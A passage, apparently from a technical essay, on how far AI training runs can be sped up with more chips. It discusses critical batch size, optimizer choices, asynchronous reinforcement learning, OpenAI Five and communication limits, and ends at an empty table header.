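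McCandlish and colleagues had found something similar in small language models, where the noise scale depended on the loss and hardly at all on the number of parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Zhang and colleagues with a different formula. But dataset size had no consistent effect in Shallue and colleagues' experiments. This may be because a larger dataset doesn't have to mean longer training when a model can make many passes through it.

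Zhang and colleagues' results imply that larger runs can use more chips but also need more steps. With ten times as much data, the critical batch size roughly triples, and the number of steps at that batch size grows about 3.4-fold. If the model also has ten times as many parameters, the run needs about 100 times the compute. Additional chips can handle most of that increase, as long as developers can keep the larger model's step time down.

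Developers choose batch sizes for large models that are roughly what this formula suggests. For Llama 1's 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a critical batch size of about 9 million tokens, and Meta used 4 million. For DeepSeek's 14 trillion tokens, it gives about 27 million, and DeepSeek used 60 million. But Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 24 billion tokens, so the DeepSeek estimate applies their formula to nearly 600 times as many tokens as they tested.

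Below the critical size, batch size can have very little effect on the final loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens at four batch sizes, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 when 2 million was included. Increasing the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens cuts the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000. A developer with enough chips could have finished the run up to eight times faster, with the same amount of data and nearly the same loss.

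Other kinds of language models may need even fewer additional steps as data grows. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. The batch size that gave the best final loss rose almost in proportion to the number of training tokens, so ten times as much data would need hardly any more steps. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this optimum from the critical batch size, which marks a trade-off between time and computation.

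### Changing the batch size during a run

If the critical batch size rises during training, a batch that suits the end of a run is too large for the beginning. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the change in two OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained and published with their data. They resumed training from copies of each model saved at different points, trying several batch sizes from each copy. After 2 billion more tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was within 0.01 of the losses with smaller ones.

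The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. The method assumes that a model which has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later, but at the largest batch sizes, 2 billion tokens is only about 120 steps.

Merrill and colleagues also computed the gradient noise scale for the same models, and it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. McCandlish and colleagues' theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers of language models generally use Adam or similar optimizers, which adjust the step for each parameter separately. The simple version of the noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction. These problems undermine the noise scale as a predictor of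 a language model's critical batch size, but not the trade-off curve, which researchers can fit to counted steps without measuring noise. Zhang and colleagues used a formula of the same form.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller OLMo model again, starting with the original batch size and doubling it twice as the critical batch size rose. The new run reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps. If step time had stayed constant, training would have been 1.75 times as fast, but it would have needed four times as many chips after the second doubling.

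Much of this saving probably came simply from using larger batches, since the original run kept its batch at the starting size. McCandlish and colleagues had predicted that varying the batch size would have only a small benefit over the best fixed size. They predicted a benefit of about 4% for a network that reads house numbers, although the measured benefit appeared to be larger.

Developers can also increase the batch size later in a run, when they would normally lower the learning rate. Smith and colleagues used this idea on ImageNet with simpler optimizers, and *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to Adam. Whenever an ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by the square root of 2 and doubles the batch size.

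The shape of the learning-rate schedule determines how many steps Seesaw can save. Meterez and colleagues calculate the saving for an ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero along a quarter of a cosine wave. When the ordinary rate has fallen to half its peak, Seesaw's batch is twice its original size, so the model takes half as many steps to process the same data. Over the whole schedule, the number of steps falls to 2/π of the original, a saving of 36%.

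Meterez and colleagues measured savings close to that limit in models with 150 million to 600 million parameters, using the same amount of computation. At a batch size of about a million tokens, the largest model finished with a loss of 2.7132 under Seesaw and 2.7128 under the ordinary schedule. Schedules that increased the batch size more aggressively did worse. Seesaw also did worse than the ordinary schedule when training started well above the critical batch size, and the gap widened as the batch size grew.

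Developers of large language models already use schedules of this kind. Meterez and colleagues list Llama, NVIDIA's Nemotron, OLMo and Apertus as examples, and write that developers tune such schedules by trial and error. They also argue that Merrill and colleagues' rule, which raises the learning rate each time the batch size doubles, would eventually make training unstable if a developer kept applying it; Merrill and colleagues applied it only twice.

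### How the minimum depends on the method

Batch schedules reduce the number of steps without changing the optimizer, but a different optimizer can change the trade-off. Shallue and colleagues found an early example in momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one. Momentum didn't change the number of steps with small batches, provided the learning rate was well tuned. With large batches it cut the number considerably, because perfect scaling continued to larger batch sizes.

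A more recent example is Muon, an alternative to AdamW (the common version of Adam). AdamW sets the size of each parameter's update from that parameter's recent gradients. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and makes the update about equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, compares how much time and how many chips the optimizers Muon and AdamW need to reach the same loss. The researchers trained models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 TPUs. Muon reached the target loss sooner on the same number of chips and needed fewer chips to reach it in the same time.

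Muon kept its advantage over AdamW well beyond the critical batch size. In tests on larger models, AdamW needed more tokens than Muon at every batch size, and the ratio of their token counts did not shrink as batches grew. To reach a loss of 3.2, models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon. A developer who switches to Muon can therefore use more chips before adding further chips yields little speedup.

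Training with Muon can take fewer steps than with AdamW but more time, because each Muon step requires more calculation. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested small models on a single GPU. Muon gave better results than AdamW on all four tasks when both used the same amount of data. But it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, and the optimizer took up more than half of the training time. Given equal time, Muon was better on the two image tasks and AdamW was better on the two language tasks.

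But their language models used only 4,096 tokens per step. Muon's extra work depends on the size of the matrices, not the batch, so its share of each step shrinks as batches grow. Essential AI's comparison is more relevant to runs on many chips.

The largest possible batch is the whole dataset. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) describes image-recognition networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The full-batch run took 3,000 steps, 39 times fewer than the standard run's 117,000. When the researchers enlarged the dataset tenfold with altered copies of the images, accuracy was 95.1% with full batches and 95.2% with small ones.

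The full-batch runs needed a modified method to do this well. The researchers limited the size of unusually large gradients and added a penalty to make up for the missing noise. Without those changes, 3,000 steps on the enlarged dataset reached only 88.4% accuracy. The full-batch runs also used far more computation. If the standard run used batches of 128 images, a common choice, it processed about 15 million images. Three thousand passes through the original 50,000 photographs process 150 million, and the same number through the enlarged dataset process 1.5 billion. A developer with enough chips could still have finished a full-batch run much sooner than the standard one.

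### When larger batches give a worse model

These results suggest that more chips can shorten a run without making the model worse, though the run takes some extra computation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* describes an exception. Developers train most language models on each piece of text about once, but they may have to repeat data as high-quality text runs short. The models in this study trained on a fixed set of 1 billion tokens until further passes stopped helping.

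Under these conditions, small batches gave better models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens, and 3.124 with batches of 512. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* attributes the difference mainly to gradient noise, which seems to reduce memorization of repeated text. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the model took so many steps that it overfitted anyway.

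When training works best with small batches, its serial part can become extremely long. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of unique text to near the best possible loss would take over 20 years, according to the study's extrapolation. The usual way to use more chips is to increase the batch size, which would shorten the run but produce a worse model. Even with a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer GPUs sometimes gave a lower loss than a large batch on more of them.

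This is an exception to the premise that more chips produce the same result sooner, at least when the extra chips are used to run larger batches. Splitting a small batch across more chips would not change the result, but it would shorten the run only as much as developers can shorten each step.

Rearranging the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary reduced the disadvantage of large batches but did not remove it. The loss for batches of 512 sequences fell from 3.124 to 3.030, while the loss for batches of 64 fell to 2.946. For the two smaller models tested, the best batch size doubled to 128 sequences. The CIFAR-10 networks also saw their images many times, and an added penalty made up for the missing noise in their training. Attempts to find an equally reliable substitute for that noise in the language models had mixed success.

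### What mathematics says about the minimum

Mathematicians have studied the related question of how many rounds of calculation any parallel method needs to find the lowest point of a function. Their clearest results concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where a method could get stuck.

In 2018 Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer studied methods that can evaluate a function's value and slope at an enormous number of points in each round, but must choose all of those points before getting any of the round's results. They proved that for some convex functions with sharp corners, such methods need essentially as many rounds as methods that evaluate one point at a time. Their proof applies when the number of rounds is below roughly the cube root of the number of variables. In 2019 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues extended this limit to roughly the square root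 and gave a parallel method that outperforms ordinary gradient descent beyond it.

The limit on the number of rounds would not exclude large language models. The square root of a trillion parameters is a million, which is more than the roughly 233,000 steps in DeepSeek's run. The theorems also address the part of training that larger batches cannot shorten. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient at one point, but the methods in the theorems still need many rounds even though they receive exact answers at any number of points.

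But the theorems are about the worst case. Their proofs construct functions that are hard to minimize in parallel because the answers from one round give little help in choosing points beyond the next round. A neural network's loss is not convex, and the proofs don't show that it has this property. It could be easier or harder to minimize in parallel than the constructed functions.

Shallue and colleagues also note that one standard guarantee of convergence speed for convex functions does not improve with larger batches, while another allows the number of steps to fall in proportion to batch size. Their experiments showed both behaviors in the same network at different batch sizes. So far, the evidence for a minimum number of steps in neural network training comes from experiments with particular methods, and Muon and the modified full-batch runs show that a new method can lower that minimum.

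## Learning from experience that takes time to happen

Most of the experiments above used data that existed before training began, so a developer could make batches as large as the chips could process. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data by attempting tasks. A program scores each attempt, called a rollout, and the optimizer makes successful behavior more likely. A rollout might be a game, a written solution to a math problem, or a session in which a language model uses software tools.

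Rollouts add a second serial chain to the chain of optimizer steps. A game unfolds move by move and a written answer token by token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a model cannot compute a token before it has the previous one. The rollouts for the next round should then come from the updated model, because they need to show what it does well and badly now. If every round waits for all its rollouts, then

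wall-clock time = number of rounds × (time of the longest rollout + time of the update)

More chips can run more rollouts at once, but a rollout that is already running doesn't finish any sooner because others run beside it. (Splitting the model across chips can shorten the time per token, within limits set by communication.)

### When the longest rollout sets the pace

Language models' rollouts vary greatly in length. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, where the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times as long as the median. They report that generation took 50% to 80% of the time in each round.

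Suppose each round needs 1,000 responses, and the model takes 0.02 seconds per token. Of these, 900 have 2,000 tokens and take 40 seconds, 90 have 6,000 tokens and take 2 minutes, and 10 have 30,000 tokens and take 10 minutes. Each chip can generate ten responses side by side without slowing down, so 100 chips can start all of them at once. The update takes 200 seconds on 100 chips, and each doubling of the number of chips halves that time.

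| Chips | Generation | Update | 300 rounds | Generating capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 s | 200 s | 66.7 h | 8.8% |
| 200 | 600 s | 100 s | 58.3 h | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 600 s | 20 s | 51.7 h | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 600 s | 0 s | 50.0 h | – |

After two minutes, 99% of the responses are complete, and nearly all the chips are idle for the next eight minutes. Using ten times as many chips makes the run only 1.3 times faster.

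Measurements at Meituan show a similar problem. Hu and colleagues compared their system with ordinary synchronous training on 64 and 128 GPUs. Their figures imply that doubling the GPUs raised the throughput of synchronous training by only about 14%.

A developer could shorten each round by abandoning the longest responses, but these often contain the reasoning the model most needs to learn, and dropping them biases training toward problems with short answers.

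### Learning from outdated rollouts

The usual remedy is to have some chips generate responses continuously while others update the model with whatever responses are ready. Updates then don't have to wait for a long response, but several can happen while it is being generated. The optimizer then uses a response that came from an older version of the model.

Optimizers can correct for this by weighting responses. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to produce a response, that response counts double. The weight for a whole response is a product over its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the response gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few such responses can outweigh the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that these large weights add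 noise to the gradient. Developers often cap them, which reduces the noise but makes the correction incomplete.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared synchronous and asynchronous training at ByteDance. On six GPUs, an update took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training and 26.2 seconds with asynchronous training, which is 3.7 times as fast. But the model learned less from each asynchronous update. The table gives the best average accuracy on six math benchmarks within 300 updates.

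| Training | Written solutions | Solutions using code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, with filtering | 41.3% | 47.9% |

The filter in the last row, used by Li and colleagues at ByteDance, discards surplus responses, starting with those likely to be most out of date. When chips generate responses faster than the optimizer can use them, finished responses pile up and grow more outdated with every update. Adding more generating chips would then lengthen the queue without speeding up training. Updates with the filter took 28.2 seconds. For written solutions, filtered training matched the synchronous accuracy with 47% less GPU time, a reduction of about 1.9-fold. This is well short of the 3.7-fold speedup per update, which the team measured on a smaller system.

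Meituan's system instead keeps several versions of the model running, up to a set limit, so that each response finishes under the version that started it. On 128 GPUs, it had 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training, and with a limit of three versions, the model's scores in training stayed close to the synchronous ones. Doubling the GPUs from 64 to 128 raised its throughput by 46%, compared with 14% for synchronous training. On 4,096 chips, generation was 3.6 times as fast for math problems and up to 6.2 times as fast for agent tasks, where lengths vary more.

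Training under such a limit still has a minimum serial time, but a shorter one. With three active versions, a fourth cannot start until the oldest has finished its longest response. In the example above, that allows at most three updates every 600 seconds, so the 300 rounds would need at least 16.7 hours instead of 50, however many chips are used.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI faced an extreme case of this problem when it trained OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A training game could take up to two hours, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). If the optimizer had waited for complete games played with the latest parameters, it could have made one update every two hours, or 2,160 in the 180 days of training. The actual system processed a batch about every two seconds,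 so it made that many updates in about 72 minutes.

At first, the machines that played the games sent in data only after a game ended. By then the data could be hours old and thousands of updates out of date, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched new parameters about once a minute. In tests, a delay of a few minutes, or about eight published versions of the parameters, slowed learning considerably.

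OpenAI (2019) says the program experienced about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years per day of training. The games ran at about half normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many. At that speed, gathering 250 years of play a day requires running roughly 180,000 games at once.

Larger batches also shortened the run, though less than in proportion. In small experiments covering early training, Berner and colleagues raised the batch from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps, with more machines to play the games and more GPUs to learn from them. Eight times the hardware made learning about 2.5 times faster. They estimate that a later two-month run with the larger batch would have taken five months with the smaller one. (At its peak, OpenAI Five used batches of 2.9 million time steps.)

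On the trade-off curve from the previous section, a 2.5-fold speedup implies a critical batch size of only about 270,000 time steps, while the noise-scale estimate for the same game was more than 8 million observations. The measured speedup was probably smaller than it could have been because the researchers did not tune the learning rate for each batch size and because they measured early in training, when critical batch sizes are usually low. The speedup seemed to grow as the program became more skilled.

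The length of the run depended partly on how many chips OpenAI had. After OpenAI Five lost at a tournament in 2018, OpenAI gave it eight times as much training compute. OpenAI was already using most of the project's hardware to train it, so it added compute in "the only way available to us: training for longer". The run also took longer because the team kept changing the program and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. A new program trained from scratch with the final settings surpassed OpenAI Five in two months with about a fifth of the compute.

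### Larger batches for language models

In August 2026, Li and colleagues at Tencent tested whether larger batches save time when the number of chips stays the same. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 language model on math problems, generating eight responses to each problem and rewarding the better ones. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and recorded how long each run took to reach about 77% accuracy on problems from a math competition.

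| Responses per update | Updates | Total responses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.56 h |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.90 h |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.54 h |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.77 h |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.42 h |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,610 | 14.68 h |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,610 | 14.00 h |

Raising the number of responses per update from 1,024 to 8,192 cut the time by 29%, though the total number of responses stayed the same. The time was saved in generating text. For every token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, but one reading serves all the responses the chip is generating side by side. In a separate experiment with another model, collecting four times as many responses took only 1.74 times as long, a 2.29-fold rise in throughput. Larger batches don't save time on the updates themselves, which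 already keep the chips busy, and doubling the batch roughly doubled how long an update took.

Above 8,192 responses per update, the model needed 60% more responses to reach the target, which outweighed the higher throughput. Without an increase in the learning rate, the run with 2,048 responses per update took 16.93 hours instead of 9.54. All these times are approximate because the researchers tested accuracy only at intervals, and the models they compared scored between 76.7% and 79.6%.

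The larger batches would be more useful to a developer with more chips. They cut the number of updates from 120 to 15, but each update took nearly six times as long on fixed hardware, and extra chips could shorten that time. Suppose each update had to wait for one response of 16,000 tokens at 0.02 seconds per token, or 320 seconds. Even with unlimited chips, 120 updates would take at least 10.7 hours, while 15 would take at least 1.3 hours.

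Learning more from each batch of rollouts can also reduce the number of rounds. *Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes two trial updates on the same batch and uses them to predict where several more would lead. It then moves the parameters partway to that point, calculates a new gradient there and makes one real update. On three language models, this method matched the best score of ordinary training in 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer rounds. Wall-clock time on four GPUs fell less, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4.

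The time saving was smaller because each round took about 1.5 times as long. A round needed three backward passes instead of one, but still only one set of rollouts. If that tripled the updating time, updating must have taken about a quarter of an ordinary round. When Swapnil and colleagues applied the method to training on existing examples, with no rollouts, it took about a quarter as many steps but was only 1.2 to 1.4 times faster. The number of rounds, like the number of optimizer steps, therefore depends on the training method, and reducing it helps most when rollouts are slow.

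### Whether copies can pool what they learn

AlphaZero could play games on 5,000 chips at once because one network learned from all the games. This may not work for every kind of learning. Suppose a developer makes ten copies of a model with the abilities of a young child. For an hour, one copy studies Portuguese, another practices chess, a third learns to cook in a simulated kitchen, and so on. Can the developer combine what they learned into one model that is as good as a single copy that had done all ten things in turn?

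Within a single optimizer step, model copies can pool what they learn from different material, because data parallelism already combines their gradients. But an hour of learning may involve thousands of steps, and the parameters of copies that update separately diverge. The parameter changes that taught one copy chess may not work in a copy that has adapted to Portuguese.

People learn from one stream of experience and cannot merge their memories, but this is only weak evidence against pooling. Animals cannot copy themselves or combine their brains, so no selection pressure favored a way of learning that would allow it. Their inability to merge also doesn't show that learning in series produces better results.

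The argument for pooling the copies' experience is that more data helps. Gradients are noisy, and a batch that covers ten activities gives a better estimate of what would improve the model at all of them. Even if merging the copies' parameters does not work, a central model can learn from the records of all ten copies before it acts again.

These arguments make it likely that parallel experience is useful, but they don't show how much time it saves. If one copy would need 30 years of experience, ten copies might need 15 years or only three. Pooled records also have the same weakness as outdated rollouts, because the copy practicing chess chose its moves without knowing what the other nine had just learned. This hardly matters for skills as unrelated as chess and Portuguese, but it matters a lot when one lesson depends on another.

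### When later lessons depend on earlier ones

In a hypothetical game with 100 stages, one of ten actions at each stage leads to the next stage and the other nine end the game. The player doesn't know which action is right. A million random attempts run in parallel will get about six stages in, because the chance of guessing six actions correctly is one in a million. The next million attempts can repeat those six actions and explore the next six stages, so finishing the game takes about 17 rounds. Running a trillion attempts per round, a million times as many, adds about 12 stages each round and reduces the total only to about nine rounds.

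Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They studied learners that collect a large number of attempts in parallel, update their strategy, and repeat. For a standard class of problems with H stages, in the worst case the number of rounds must be at least roughly

H / log_d(N × H)

where N is the number of attempts per round and d is the number of features that describe each situation and action. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, even a huge increase in parallel attempts has little effect. They give medical treatment as an example. If the first stage of a treatment does not work, patients may drop out, leaving too little data to learn how to carry out the next stage.

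Enough parallel attempts could replace all the rounds, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of stages. In the 100-stage game, a single round would take around 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for learners that collect all their data without adapting. But in problems without stages, collecting data this way works about as well as adapting.

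These results describe the worst case, in which a learner can discover what comes later only by trial and error. A student of algebra has to know arithmetic first, but does not have to rediscover either, because textbooks cover both. A developer can put both in the same batch from the first step. The model may still learn arithmetic before it can make much use of the algebra, but it would do so over optimizer steps, which may take seconds, rather than over rounds of slow experience. Huang and colleagues also note that the number of rounds could fall if attempts started from a wide variety of situations. For instance, a Go program could practice endgames without first playing well enough to reach them.

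### Experience at the world's pace

Games and written answers run on computers, so faster chips and better software can speed them up. But a robot that takes ten minutes to assemble a shelf does not work faster when its developer buys more chips. If learning takes 300 rounds and each needs a new attempt, the robot's training lasts at least 50 hours. More robots would provide more attempts per round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take ten minutes. Gathering as much experience in 180 days as OpenAI Five did would take about 91,000 robots working around the clock.

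Changing the strategy can also be slower than collecting the data. Huang and colleagues mention hospitals and online education, where a new strategy has to pass tests before use, but thousands of patients or students could then provide data at once.

Some experiments take much longer. If a system is learning to breed better wheat and gets one harvest a year, ten rounds take ten years, whether it has ten fields or ten thousand. For a given method, the minimum time depends on how fast wheat grows and hardly at all on the number of chips. Wall-clock time is therefore much closer to being a property of the capability gain than it is for Go.

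How often AI training will face such limits depends on how much real-time experience developers can replace with simulations and recordings. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience its methods needed could be impractical outside games and simulations, but it had also trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, then run the result on a physical robot. Recorded video and text can also supply experience that developers don't have to wait for. If a good simulation of wheat could replace seven of the ten harvests, the breeding program would still need three years in the field, plus the time needed to run the simulations on the available chips.

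## How short one step can be

Beyond the critical batch size, a developer with more chips can finish a run much sooner only by making each step shorter. Training steps for large models currently take seconds. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists average step times of 8 to 19 seconds for five production runs at ByteDance, on clusters of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs.

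### Arithmetic, memory and messages

Most of a step's time is spent on arithmetic, mainly multiplying large matrices. This time is inversely proportional to the number of chips that share the work equally.

Chips also have to read the matrices from memory and write the results back. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but its memory supplies only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the H100 must do about 300 operations for every byte it moves, or its arithmetic units will sit idle some of the time. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ operations and moves 3n² bytes, so the H100 needs matrices with about 900 rows to avoid this. If developers split the work more finely so that n halves, the arithmetic shrinks eightfold but the memory traffic only fourfold.

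The time a message takes between chips depends on the link's latency, which is the delay before any of the data arrives, and its bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second.

time for a message = latency + size / bandwidth

On a link with a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, a one-gigabyte message takes about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it due to bandwidth, while a one-kilobyte message takes just over 5 microseconds, mostly latency. Splitting the work among more chips makes many messages smaller, but each message still has the same latency. Developers can add bandwidth by installing more links, but this doesn't reduce latency.

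Software can trade bandwidth for lower latency. Slides from ETH Zurich (2025) compare three protocols in NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs. One uses nearly the full bandwidth but takes about 6 microseconds to pass data from one GPU to the next. Another takes about 1 microsecond but uses only 25% to 50% of the bandwidth. The third takes 2 microseconds and uses 95% of the bandwidth.

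Small delays add up when messages are frequent. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the fixed delay of each exchange slowed large training runs of Apertus, even though the network had enough bandwidth. The engineers combined many small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones.

Larger clusters also have longer connections. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which the latency between GPUs in neighboring racks is 7 times that within a rack. Between buildings, it is 30 times as high.

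### What each way of dividing the work costs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for the traffic each kind of parallelism creates. The table's last column shows what the formulas imply for a single chip when more chips share the same batch.

| Method | When chips exchange data | Traffic per chip as chips are added |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Once per step | Nearly constant |
| Tensor parallelism | In every layer | Falls with the square root of the number of chips |
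| Pipeline parallelism | Between stages | Nearly constant, but small |
| Expert parallelism | In every layer with experts | Falls roughly in proportion |

In data parallelism, each chip receives about two numbers per parameter in every step, whether there are ten chips or ten thousand. Chips can send the gradients of the last layers while they work on the earlier ones, so the exchange adds almost no time as long as the arithmetic takes much longer. As with ResNet-50, the exchange becomes a bottleneck once each chip's share of the batch gets too small.

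Communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with arithmetic, because a layer usually cannot continue until its exchange is complete. With four times as many chips, each chip does a quarter of the arithmetic but still exchanges half as much data as before. Developers therefore tend to use tensor parallelism only among GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection within a server or rack.

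Pipelines send little data, and they lose time mainly because stages sit idle. The most efficient schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider removes the idle time, but only if developers cut the batch into at least 2 × stages − 1 pieces. A pipeline with 100 stages needs at least 199 pieces, and each chip must use its parameters again for every piece. When the batch size is fixed, more pieces mean fewer tokens in each, so chips spend a larger share of the time reading memory.

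The time it takes to send data between experts depends heavily on the network. *X-MoE* (2025) reports this time for 8 to 1,024 GPUs of the American supercomputer Frontier. The time per exchange was stable between 32 and 256 GPUs and then rose sharply, with some exchanges taking over half a second. A rack of Frontier holds up to 256 GPUs, and the researchers suspect that traffic between racks ran into congestion from other users' jobs. They spread experts over at most 256 GPUs as a result.

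Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck and developers combine several kinds of parallelism, utilization falls with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips would therefore make training 1.6 to 1.7 times faster. When latency is the bottleneck, each doubling of the chips halves utilization, so training gets no faster.

### Azure's 99.8%

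In some very large systems, communication takes up little of each step. In Azure's MLPerf run with Llama 3.1 405B, a step took about 1.27 seconds on 8,192 GPUs. Traffic between racks kept the GPUs waiting for about 20 milliseconds of that, according to Microsoft's *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026). Azure also tested 7,168 GPUs and reported a weak-scaling efficiency of 99.8%.

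Azure gave each GPU the same amount of work on both systems, so the larger system processed a batch one-seventh larger. A step took 1.2734 seconds on the smaller system and 1.2712 on the larger one. The 99.8% is the ratio of these times, though by the usual definition the efficiency was slightly over 100%. The result is good evidence that the network could handle another 1,024 GPUs. It does not mean that Azure could shorten a fixed run equally well, since the batch grew and each step took almost as long.

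To speed up a fixed run without changing its method, Azure would have had to divide the smaller system's batch among all 8,192 GPUs and cut each step to about 1.11 seconds. Each GPU would have had an eighth less arithmetic per step, but about the same gradient traffic to overlap with it. The larger batch could instead shorten the run by reducing the number of steps, but only as far as the critical batch size allows. The test also increased the number of GPUs by only 14%.

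Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives more relevant figures: 43% utilization on about 8,000 GPUs and 41% on about 16,000, with the same number of tokens in each batch. Doubling the GPUs therefore made a step about 1.9 times faster, a strong-scaling efficiency of 95%. The paper attributes the loss to the smaller share of the batch that each copy of the model processed. CoreWeave's efficiency of 69% over a fourfold increase in GPUs, measured by the time to reach a target, suggests that such losses grow as developers divide the work further.

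### Choosing the batch and the division together

The batch size affects both how many chips can share a step and how many steps training takes. Developers often choose the batch size for efficient learning and, separately, the kinds of parallelism for speed. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed in *LIBRA* that making these choices separately can waste a lot of time. They trained Code LLaMA 34B (34 billion parameters) to the same loss on 128 GPUs with three sets of these choices. The token counts below are calculated from the speeds and times in the paper.

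| Goal of the tuning | Tokens per second | Tokens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 154,000 | 71 billion | 128 h |
| Learning per token | 58,000 | 33 billion | 158 h |
| Both together | 121,000 | 39 billion | 88 h |

The run that took the least time had neither the highest speed nor the fewest tokens. In another example, with a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 GPUs available, the best arrangement used only 8 GPUs for batches of 16 sequences and all 64 for batches of 256.

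LIBRA makes these choices during training. It starts several short trials from the same checkpoint with different batch sizes and measures how much each one lowers the loss per token. It combines these results with each batch size's speed under the best division of work to predict which choice will reach the next target soonest. The trials and other tuning took 0.3% to 3.5% of the total time. On average, LIBRA reached the target loss in 31.1% less time than two existing tools that tune only the division of work.

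LIBRA's advantage over the best alternative rose from 7–9% on 8 and 16 GPUs to 16–17% on 32 and 64. Good choices may therefore matter more as systems grow, although Lyu and colleagues tested at most 256 GPUs.

### How large a three-month run can be

Testing the limits of parallel training would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated them instead. They asked how much computation a three-month run could include before communication reduced utilization, and the most it could include at any efficiency.

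Their model network is a stack of blocks, each with two large matrix multiplications. They leave out other operations, such as the comparisons between tokens that Transformers make, because these usually need much less arithmetic. They assume 20 training tokens for each parameter, a rule from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model. The batch is about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's and grows with the sixth root of compute, so a million times the compute allows a batch ten times as large. The number of layers grows roughly as the parameter count to the power of 0.27.

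For a run of a given size, a program searches the possible combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for the smallest cluster that can finish in time. It calculates the length of a step as

step time = network latency + exposed gradient exchange + max(hidden gradient exchange, pipeline time)

pipeline time = [max(matrix multiplication, hidden exchanges) + exposed exchanges] / (1 − idle share)

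Exchanges are "hidden" if the chips can compute at the same time and "exposed" if they have to wait. When tasks overlap, the formulas take the maximum of their times because the chips can't go on until the longest one finishes. The time for matrix multiplication includes the time spent reading memory.

In the model, chips never fail or slow down, and every expert receives the same number of tokens. These assumptions favor large runs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their results to err on the optimistic side. The table gives the compute at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

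| GPU | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
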